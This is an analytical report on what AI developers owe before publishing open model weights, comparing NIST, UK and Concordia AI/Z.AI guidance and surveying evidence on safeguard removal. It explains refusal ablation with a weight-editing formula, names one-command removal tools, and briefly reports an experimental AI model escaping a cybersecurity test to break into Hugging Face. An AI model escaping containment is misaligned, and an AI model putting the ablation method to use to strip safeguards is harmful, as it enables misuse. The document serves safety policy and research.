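# The Duty of AI Developers to Anticipate Modification of the Models They Release

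## What changes when a model's weights are released

Some AI developers publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and retrain. If other people can foreseeably use such a model to cause harm, what must its developer do before releasing it?

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Setting those numbers through training is expensive. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models that the company published in August 2025 has about 117 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of processor time to train. Its file is about 61 gibibytes, and a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory can run it. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes. The developer therefore bears nearly all of the cost, and anyone who later downloads the weights gets the result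 without paying for the training.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers don't release the training code and data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that nobody outside the company can access, through chat applications and paid APIs, to full publication of weights, code and data. A hosted model is one that people can use only through its developer's servers.

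The organisation that trains a model and first releases it is the original developer. Anyone who later changes the model is a downstream modifier, and the changed model is a derivative. A company that adapts a model to write up medical notes is a downstream modifier, and so is a person who removes the model's refusals and posts the result online. Other people can then modify the derivative, often in another country. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) observes that these long chains of modification make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

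### Where the safeguards are

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on new data, which changes its weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company usually does this. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

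Refusal training applies the same technique to harmful requests by rewarding the model for declining them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss this way to refuse requests for illicit advice, among other things, and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a refusal. The learned refusal is a pattern in the same weights that encode the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so a developer can't lock it separately. Anyone who has the weights can train them further, toward whatever behavior they want.

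Refusal training and data filtering are safeguards inside the weights. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. A hosted service can filter every request and answer, watch for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. Anthropic relied heavily on such measures for Fable 5, a hosted model that it launched in June 2026. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not appear to be possible for any provider today. The company planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to monitor closely enough to detect and shut down the ones that succeeded.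 It also required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study them. With this approach, the developer expects some attacks to get through and must be able to see them and respond.

Almost none of that still works once someone downloads the weights. The original developer can no longer close a user's account or monitor traffic. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial for a user to disable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says they still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give honest businesses something to build into their products. OpenAI warned that some companies using gpt-oss would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its hosted services.

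Safeguards built into a model's weights are released with them and work as long as nobody changes the weights. But a downstream modifier can remove them quickly and cheaply, according to the UK AI Security Institute, although some kinds resist removal longer than others. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards already exist.

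Some of this removal is accidental. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals. A company adapting a model for medical notes may unintentionally do the same, perhaps without noticing.

Tse and colleagues also expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. This is only partly reassuring, since they also note that a modifier can pass a derivative on. One capable modifier can therefore supply many people who could not have done the work themselves.

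### Patching and recall

Casper and colleagues compare two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI says the update reached everyone on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a hosted model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

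The other release is OpenAI's gpt-oss. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI had acknowledged in the model card that determined attackers could retrain gpt-oss, and that the company would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access.

GPT-4o and gpt-oss differ in the remedies available, but Casper and colleagues do not allege a comparable fault in gpt-oss. Testing before launch missed the problem with GPT-4o, which matters to anyone releasing weights. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. OpenAI could withdraw the model after its tests missed the problem, whereas an original developer that publishes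 weights cannot recall them and has to rely on testing before release.

A larger withdrawal followed in 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July. Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but could comply within hours. If the weights had been released, the company could not have withdrawn copies that other people had already downloaded.

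Partial remedies exist for open weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can still find a copy that somebody saved or re-uploaded. The original developer can also publish a safer replacement, but it cannot make people switch, and the people it would most like to stop have the most reason to keep the old version.

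Hosted models can also be modified. Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data and the company trains a private version of its model on it. Casper and colleagues note that several published demonstrations of safeguard removal used these services, and that detecting harmful training data that a customer has disguised remains an open technical problem. However, the provider keeps the modified model on its own servers, where it can monitor use and shut the model down. It would lose this control over any stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they judged that current security might not stop the most capable attackers.

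### What open weights are good for

The features that make a released model hard to control also make it useful, most plainly for research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, which a programming interface does not provide. Casper and colleagues cite R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose release let outside researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and test a model with the same tools an attacker would use.

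Releasing a model's weights also helps with privacy, because an organisation can run the model on its own machines without sending sensitive records to anyone. It can also work without a reliable internet connection. OpenAI singled out global health as a field where privacy and cost constraints make open models valuable.

Local adaptation matters most to people whom large developers serve badly. On a professionally translated exam, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting scored 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba. A team in Nigeria that wants to narrow that gap can fine-tune the weights itself instead of waiting for the developer to do it.

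The argument that open weights promote competition comes largely from businesses that stand to benefit. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter also signed by Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, argues that open weights lower costs, create rivals at every level of the industry and keep customers from becoming locked into one provider. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and cheap models would help them sell more. Their argument still has merit. When Fable 5 was suspended, customers who had built on it lost it overnight, for reasons that had nothing to do with them. The letter also concedes that the original developer cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

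There is demand for open-weight models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*.

Released weights can help defenders, as they did in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone conducting one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days,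 and the analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. Hall reports that the intruder was an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test.

Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, explicitly said that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could also narrow the gap by giving vetted defenders special access, as some already do. Still, the company needed a capable model without a provider's filter, and an attacker can get the same thing by downloading GLM-5.2.

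How these benefits compare with the risks depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits may outweigh the added risk if the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, though even then it depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, cite that judgement without the condition about capability, then apply their framework to frontier models, where that condition is most in doubt. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at only several months. A capability that worries the developer of a hosted model today is therefore likely to be available for download fairly soon, and the developer who releases that downloadable model can address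 the capability only before release.

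## What official guidance asks of the original developer

Guidance for developers who release weights contains four duties that people often run together:

- anticipating modification, which means working out before release who might change the model, how, and for what purpose
- testing for it, which means making such changes and measuring what the modified model can do
- reducing the risk that the tests reveal
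- delaying or withholding the release if the remaining risk is too high

A developer can anticipate modification and test for it without acting on the results. For example, it could retrain its own model as an attacker would, find that the modified model gives real help with a biological weapon, publish the finding, and release the weights the next day.

Some of these duties are also more burdensome than others. Anticipating modification takes staff time, and testing takes computing power and specialists. Withholding a model means the developer gives up the entire release and everyone else loses the benefits of having the weights. People who object strongly to withholding may not object to testing, so it matters which duty a text states and how firmly.

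### The American draft

The main American guidance on this subject is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), written by the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It is the second public draft of NIST AI 800-1. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to develop weapons, attack computer systems or produce child sexual abuse material. It excludes accidents, so a company that weakens a model's refusals by mistake falls outside the guidance until somebody exploits the result.

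NIST's definition of a covered model, taken from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, accounts for possible modification. A "dual-use foundation model" is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. A model that refuses every dangerous request can therefore still qualify. NIST adds that supplying safeguards with a model does not take it outside the definition, but does not explain what "easily" means.

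NIST advises the developer to first forecast the model's capabilities, before training, from similar models already in use. The developer then writes threat profiles, each identifying a kind of attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm that might follow. An appendix on chemical and biological misuse lists factors to assess, including the attacker's ability to fine-tune a model on private data and to get around safeguards.

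The advice on testing is more specific. In Practice 4.1, NIST tells evaluators to get the highest score they can on tests of dangerous capability by adjusting the prompts, adding software tools, fine-tuning the model or using other means. This is called elicitation. Without it, a score may only show what the model can do for someone who hasn't tried very hard. If an attacker could put in more effort or money than the evaluators did, NIST says the developer should allow for the difference when interpreting the results, but it gives no method for calculating the allowance.

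Practice 4.2 covers red teams, groups that the developer recruits to attack its own safeguards. NIST suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited online interface to the code and weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside a finished product. For an open-weight release, the most important results come from a red team that has the weights and faces no safeguards, since anyone who downloads the model can work under the same conditions.

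Together, these two practices come close to a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which the developer retrains its own model as a capable attacker would and then measures its dangerous capabilities. But NIST never describes this test as a single procedure. The draft mentions fine-tuning in one line, as one of several ways to raise a score, and a developer could follow the draft conscientiously without training its model to stop refusing.

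NIST recommends safeguards proportionate to the risk, along with evidence that they work before anyone relies on them. Several of the examples in Appendix B are built into the weights: data filtering, refusal training, "unlearning" methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model, and training that makes it harder for later fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. NIST also suggests releasing the model in stages, starting with a hosted version so that the developer can see its effects before publishing the weights. Many of the other examples, such as blocking users or rolling back to an earlier version, work only while the developer controls access to the model.

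If the developer still can't manage the risk adequately, Practice 5.3 advises it to determine whether the deployment should be "modified or delayed". NIST leaves that decision to the developer.

The same practice introduces the margin of safety, a buffer that the developer leaves because its measurements may be too low. Suppose a developer has decided never to release a model that lets novices complete half the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and in its tests they complete 45%. The model passes, but an attacker with another year and better training data might well raise that figure to 50%, so a developer that kept a margin of safety would hold the model back. NIST suggests a larger margin when the harm would be more severe or the estimate is less certain, but it doesn't specify sizes. The case for a large margin is strongest with open weights, because attackers can keep improving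 their methods and nobody can withdraw the model.

These practices are voluntary. NIST presents them as examples that organisations can apply as they consider appropriate and proportionate, and warns that some will not suit every context. It also acknowledges that developers may be unable to match a real attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that some of the information needed to judge weapons risks is closely guarded.

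### What the commenters wanted changed

NIST had been firmer about release six months earlier. In the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), it told developers in the heading of Practice 5.3 to pursue only deployments for which they had adequately managed the misuse risk. Cancelling a deployment was one of the options. NIST also advised each developer to set a risk threshold, the level of risk it would consider unacceptable, for every threat profile.

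Advocates of open models objected to the guidance. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a US technology policy think tank, Jung (2024) called it "inherently hostile" to releasing models openly. He argued that safeguards such as limiting access and rolling back versions are incompatible with open release. He objected mainly that NIST had ignored marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. Another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had just recommended judging open models by their marginal risks and benefits. It had found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. Jung wanted NIST to follow NTIA's approach and write separate guidance for open and closed models.

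Jung overstated his case when he wrote that the only mention of weighing benefits was in a footnote on the last page. In Practice 2.1, NIST had told developers to weigh potential benefits against misuse risks when setting their thresholds, and in Practice 1.2 it had called for a comparison with the other models and digital tools available to an attacker. His criticism was stronger for the practices governing release, which mentioned neither benefits nor that comparison. A developer reading only those practices could have concluded that it should hold back a model that added nothing to what attackers already had.

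The AI Alliance (2024), a group of companies, universities and non-profits that promotes open AI development, also asked for a marginal-risk standard. It accepted some of the four duties, agreeing that open developers should identify the most significant misuse risks and asking NIST to recommend red-teaming and suitable fine-tuning before release. It objected to making the original developer responsible for what happens after release, since developers "cannot control how others may choose to use or modify their work". It also complained that NIST expected developers to apply safety protocols that did not yet exist.

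The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body with nearly 400 member companies, also questioned feasibility. It argued that how well a developer can foresee misuse depends on how open the model is. Open developers might find it impossible to manage misuse risk adequately before release, it said, because people would take "adequately" to mean reducing the chance of harm to zero. The draft set no such standard and used the developer's own risk tolerance as the benchmark. SIIA's stronger objection was that a practice NIST intended as optional could become compulsory, because legislators in Colorado and elsewhere had begun writing NIST guidance into law.

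Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI agreed that NIST should treat open developers differently, but wanted it to ask more of them in some respects. Their comments, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which share the draft's title, say these developers should consider alternatives to open release, assess risk more extensively before releasing a highly capable model, and not release the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. The last recommendation is the clearest statement of a duty to withhold in any of the comments. It is also a blunt rule, because it depends on general capability and would cover a leading model even if its modified versions posed little danger.

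Schuett and colleagues also doubted that risk thresholds could decide a release, because nobody could yet reliably estimate the probability and severity of harm. They preferred capability thresholds, which concern what the model can do and what mitigations are in place, because evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably. They also argued that a developer would struggle to tell whether its own model met the definition. By their estimate, developers had already released at least 180 models that met the technical part of it, though few if any posed a serious risk at that time.

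### What NIST changed

NIST received comments from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society, and listed marginal risk and open models among its main revisions, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The new draft covers only the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. Practice 1.3 tells developers to account for the tools attackers already have and to measure the model against that baseline.

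This answers Jung's complaint about risk and makes two of the four duties depend on the other two. If a modified model would give attackers nothing new, the developer has no added risk to reduce and no reason under the guidance to hold the model back. The developer still has to anticipate modifications and test their effects, because otherwise it can't know what the modified model adds.

NIST also answered some of the complaints about fairness to open developers. It added the words "if necessary" to the objective on preventing theft, which makes little sense for weights that a developer gives away. A new section describes what hosting platforms, downstream modifiers and others should do, although the original developer remains the main audience. The change on benefits is less clear. NIST replaced the explicit instruction in Practice 2.1 to weigh a model's benefits against its misuse risks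 with a reference to the costs and benefits of planned mitigations.

The revisions made the duty to test more explicit but weakened the duty to withhold a model. The first draft's advice on measuring capabilities had mentioned an attacker with access to the weights but had not named fine-tuning as a method. NIST also removed cancellation from the options in Practice 5.3 and dropped the advice to set risk thresholds. It now recommends matching each dangerous capability to suitable mitigations, which resembles the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues proposed but does not set a point at which the developer must stop.

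NIST also weakened its guidance on the independence of red teams. In 2024 it told developers to rely on outside experts who were meaningfully independent of the company. By 2025 it treated independence as only one factor to consider when choosing a team. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" and praised its guidance for the wider supply chain. But it asked NIST to encourage the use of independent experts throughout, including in red teams and in evaluations before deployment. The request matters for open weights because a company that wants to publish them has an interest in a reassuring result. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), also broadly favourable, listed risk thresholds first among five requested changes.

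The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. Overall, the revision favoured those who wanted fewer obstacles to release. Its stronger language on testing was a minor setback for them, because the Alliance had already accepted testing in principle.

More than a year after the comment period closed on 15 March 2025, there was no sign of a final version of AI 800-1. Later in 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's guidelines on automated evaluations, statistical models and monitoring after deployment (AI 800-2 to AI 800-4), as well as forthcoming guidelines on other subjects, but not AI 800-1. This omission doesn't prove that NIST has abandoned the document.

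CAISI tests models, and its agreements with leading developers give it access before deployment. NIST also reports evaluations of Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2. An evaluation of weights that are already public can serve as a warning to users, but it comes too late to help the original developer decide whether to publish them.

### The British post and the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

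The UK government's AI Security Institute published its guidance as a blog post in August 2025. The post is much shorter than the NIST draft and covers only open-weight models. The institute singles out data filtering as especially important for reducing the risk, and full-access audits as especially important for measuring it. Auditors with full access can change a model's weights to find out what somebody could turn it into, which they would learn little about by only sending it questions and reading its answers. The institute calls worst-case capability evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning "a crucial step" for open-weight releases, which states the duty to test more directly than anything in either NIST draft.

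The post gives much less guidance on when a developer should hold a model back. It lists staged deployment as an option and says that withholding a high-risk system's weights can be a strong defence, but it sets no threshold for "high-risk". The institute also wrote an example checklist that a developer could use to summarise its risk management for a particular release, which would help outsiders see what the developer had skipped. However, the checklist does not set a standard that a model must meet, and the institute describes its ratings of the available techniques as best guesses.

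The newest of these texts comes from outside government. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI and published it in 2026. Z.AI's participation matters because the company itself releases open-weight models near the frontier, including the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in.

Tse and colleagues started from a general risk framework that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Much of that framework assumes that the developer controls the model after deployment. For models of intermediate risk, for example, it relies on checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model runs. Tse and colleagues go through the same six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, identify the measures that fail once the weights are public, and propose substitutes, most of which apply before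 release. Their framework covers only open-weight models that approach the frontier in dangerous domains, so developers of smaller or weaker models can largely ignore it.

It demands more anticipation from developers than NIST's guidance does. They have to consider a range of possible derivatives, made by modifiers with very different resources, instead of one finished system. Tse and colleagues say that developers should treat worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary for open-weight release, and should repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the release plan. If the model crosses certain red lines, the developer should suspend or postpone the release.

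| Duty | NIST, 2025 draft | UK AI Security Institute | Tse and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anticipate modification | Detailed advice on attackers in general; modification is one item | Takes it for granted; sets out no procedure | Explicit; covers the range of likely derivatives |
| Test for it | Advises fine-tuning to raise scores; suggests tests without safeguards | A crucial step | A necessary step |
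| Reduce the risk | Proportionate safeguards, chosen by the developer | Favours data filtering; sets no required level | Mitigation before release, required for intermediate risk |
| Delay or withhold | Consider modifying or delaying | One option among several | Suspend or postpone if the model crosses a red line |

The texts agree most about testing. Their agreement is not entirely independent, since Tse and colleagues drew on the British post for much of their advice about mitigation. Even so, a company with a commercial interest in releasing weights endorsed the strongest wording. Testing is informative whatever one thinks of open release, but a duty to withhold a model requires somebody to decide how much danger is too much. Only the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework attaches a definite consequence to that decision.

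Even under the framework by Tse and colleagues, the developer applies the rule to itself. The framework offers Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 as an example of good practice. Z.AI first had vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. It staged the release even though it could have published the weights at once. But this account rests on Z.AI's own announcement, and the framework does not report what the evaluations found or what result would have stopped the release.

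China also has official guidance from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee. Under the guidance, as Tse and colleagues describe it, model providers and open-source communities should develop shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and inform users of the risks and security responsibilities of downloaded models. These measures could help an honest downstream modifier avoid mistakes, but they don't require the original developer to find out what a dishonest modifier could do.

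None of these texts settles who is to blame when a modified model causes harm, and Tse and colleagues explicitly leave that question open. A developer could anticipate modification, run tests, reduce the risk and delay its release exactly as they recommend, and still not know whether it would be held responsible for someone else's derivative.

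## Which modifications count as foreseeable

A duty to anticipate modification is usually limited to what is foreseeable, because no developer can prepare for everything that might happen to a downloaded model. For example, developers who sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that their risk assessments should cover, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software that others may build around a model and the computing power available to run it.

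A foreseeable modification must be more than possible, but it need not be likely. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a duty covering every possible modification would have no limit. But if the duty covered only likely modifications, it would miss the most dangerous users. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. Still, if a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants its help with a weapon, the developer should expect about ten dangerous users, even though any particular user is very unlikely to be one.

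A modification is foreseeable if a competent developer would have good reason, at the time of release, to expect that someone will try it and might well succeed. The developer doesn't have to know who will do it or predict the details. Reasons to expect a modification include what people did to earlier models, what published methods allow, and who would benefit. Courts have their own tests for altered products, but this definition is enough to classify most cases.

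Most modifications rely on a fairly short list of known methods, so developers can anticipate them more easily than they can anticipate how people will use a model. NIST reasonably warns that developers will struggle to anticipate misuse because general-purpose models are so flexible.

### The change, the modifier and the date

How foreseeable a modification is depends on the kind of change, the resources of the person making it, and how long after release it happens.

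Fine-tuning is the most familiar kind of change, but a modifier can also edit the weights directly, with no training at all. In refusal ablation, which hobbyists call "abliteration", the modifier runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records its average internal activity for each set. The difference between the averages gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. The modifier then replaces each weight matrix W that feeds the model's running internal state with

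W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W

This subtracts the part of the matrix's output that points along r. The edited model can no longer produce the signal that normally precedes a refusal, but otherwise behaves much as it did before.

Modifiers can also merge the weights of two models, or compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In distillation, they train a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. They can also give a model documents or search tools without changing its weights.

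As for resources, Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor:

- Ordinary users don't change the weights. They rely on existing software, published jailbreaks and other ready-made bypass tools.
- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools to fine-tune and edit models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune an entire model, edit it, build agents with it and optimise the system around it.
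- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops models.

The original developer can't assess professional teams and ordinary users separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for ordinary users to download. Resources determine who can make a change first, but the developer can infer little from them about who will end up using the modified model.

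10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models on Hugging Face from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals. It found that people repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, in compressed formats suited to consumer hardware. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 such models, and other people made about 1,800 copies of them. Only 24% of the accounts that produced these models also redistributed models, so a modifier doesn't need a plan for distribution. One large redistributor's profile later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 compressed models persist.

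This assumes that the capable actor publishes. Hobbyists often do, but an intelligence service that had spent heavily on a derivative would probably keep it private. Tse and colleagues nevertheless recommend judging a model by the most that a well-resourced actor could extract from its weights. That is a sensible starting point for severe risks, but taken literally it would again make nearly every possible modification count as foreseeable. Actors who can match a developer's resources also have the least need for the released model.

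The date matters in judging what was foreseeable because tools for modifying models keep improving after a model's release. Before November 2025, according to 10a Labs, removing a model's refusals required working knowledge of its internals. A free program called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command. People published about 89 models with refusals removed per month in the 22 months before Heretic, and about 338 per month in the four and a half months after. Heretic was used to make slightly more than half of the later models. The other roughly 150 a month still exceed the earlier rate, so Heretic probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

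### What people have already done to released models

Deliberate removal of safeguards from text models is common. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs found 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin et al., 2025) had earlier identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on the site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The two totals aren't directly comparable because the researchers searched for and classified models differently. 10a Labs also used a language model to sort its results and didn't check the sorting against human judgement. Even a large error would leave thousands of cases, enough to put a developer on notice.

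The counts are weaker evidence of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and general chatbots were the largest category. A developer can therefore be nearly certain that someone will remove its model's refusals, and fairly confident that some criminals will use the result, without knowing how much damage they will do.

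The evidence of harm is much more direct for image models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In *Harm without limits* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, describes a dark-web forum that offered 202 fine-tuned models in December 2025, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims.

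Offenders often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. IWF reports that this can take as little as 15 minutes on an ordinary computer, and that the resulting file is easy to share. Its analysts also saw some forums ban members who tried to use hosted services, because the companies running them might identify the members.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) recorded 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* attributes part of such changes to where analysts look and what the public reports, and notes that many more open video models became available in 2025. The figures don't show how many of the videos were made with modified open models.

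Adults are targets too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) reports almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai, with just under 15 million downloads since late 2022. The IWF published its first report on AI-generated abuse material in October 2023. A developer that releases an image or video model today can't plausibly claim to be surprised when somebody adapts it to make such material.

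### Accidental loss of safety

People who modify a model without bad intent can also weaken its safeguards, even when they use harmless data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews an experiment in which the harmless examples that weakened safeguards most tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. A company would have no obvious reason to exclude such examples from its data.

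Screening training data with toxicity filters can catch openly harmful examples, but according to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), harmless-looking examples that weaken safety tend to pass. One explanation the paper discusses is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the model's weights, which would make its effects easy for unrelated training to disturb.

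Adapting a model for medical use can make it less safe, but doesn't always. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety fell in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved in UltraMedical, and that in MedGemma the effect depended on the model's size. So an original developer can foresee that some companies will make its model less safe by adapting it for medical notes, but not which companies will do so.

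These accidents can spread, since organisations may reuse someone else's fine-tuned model without repeating the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines this supply-chain risk. A malicious user can also download a model that an honest company weakened by mistake. The original developer has better remedies against accidents than against attacks, because someone who weakens a model by accident wants the safeguards to work. The developer can warn modifiers about the problem, publish tests for them to run after fine-tuning, and provide safety examples to mix into their training data.

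### The safety gap

How much a foreseeable modification matters depends on what dangerous capability the safeguards were suppressing. To measure this, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying the share of dangerous requests the model answers by its score on a multiple-choice test of related knowledge. The safety gap is the difference between this estimate with the safeguards in place and after someone removes them.

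Researchers tested five of Meta's Llama-3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed safeguards with refusal ablation and with fine-tuning. One version of the fine-tuning used only 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They also fine-tuned models on harmless data to imitate accidental removal of safeguards. The largest Llama was too big for their ablation setup, so they only fine-tuned it.

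The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biological weapons. Removing their safeguards raised that rate to as much as 95% but barely changed their knowledge scores, which were about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of requests, their effective dangerous capability, the response rate multiplied by the knowledge score, would be 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81. With safeguards in place, most of the Llama models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size, although one 70-billion-weight model was more compliant from the start. The gap between the intact and modified models widened with size in both families. A developer that tested only the intact models would have seen little sign that the larger ones posed more danger.

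The trend is more informative than the levels. By this measure the smallest Llama is about two-thirds as dangerous as the largest, which is hard to believe, and random guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%. The knowledge questions are harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that models may do worse on dangerous ones. They also caution that two model families are too few to establish a general rule, and that neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

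Removing the safeguards did not always make the models less useful. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of the Llama models' answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Ablation hardly affected the quality of these answers. Tse and colleagues advise developers to estimate the gap before training, while they can still change the model's planned size.

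### Six cases

Removing refusals is plainly foreseeable, and some of the demand for it is commercial. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a model made by the French developer Mistral, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face. The original developer can't prevent this, but it can assess the model as though the refusals were gone and use that assessment to decide whether to release it. Refusal training still deters casual misuse, but it shouldn't count for much in an estimate of what a determined attacker could do.

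A modifier might go further and train the model on public hazardous text, such as scientific papers about dangerous pathogens. The developer could have foreseen this, since the text is available and the training methods are standard. The developer can collect similar material, train its own copy of the model on it and measure the difference, as in a worst-case fine-tuning test. It can also filter such material out of the original training data, so that the modifier has more to teach the model. Tse and colleagues point out that filtering won't stop someone from giving the model a hazardous document to read.

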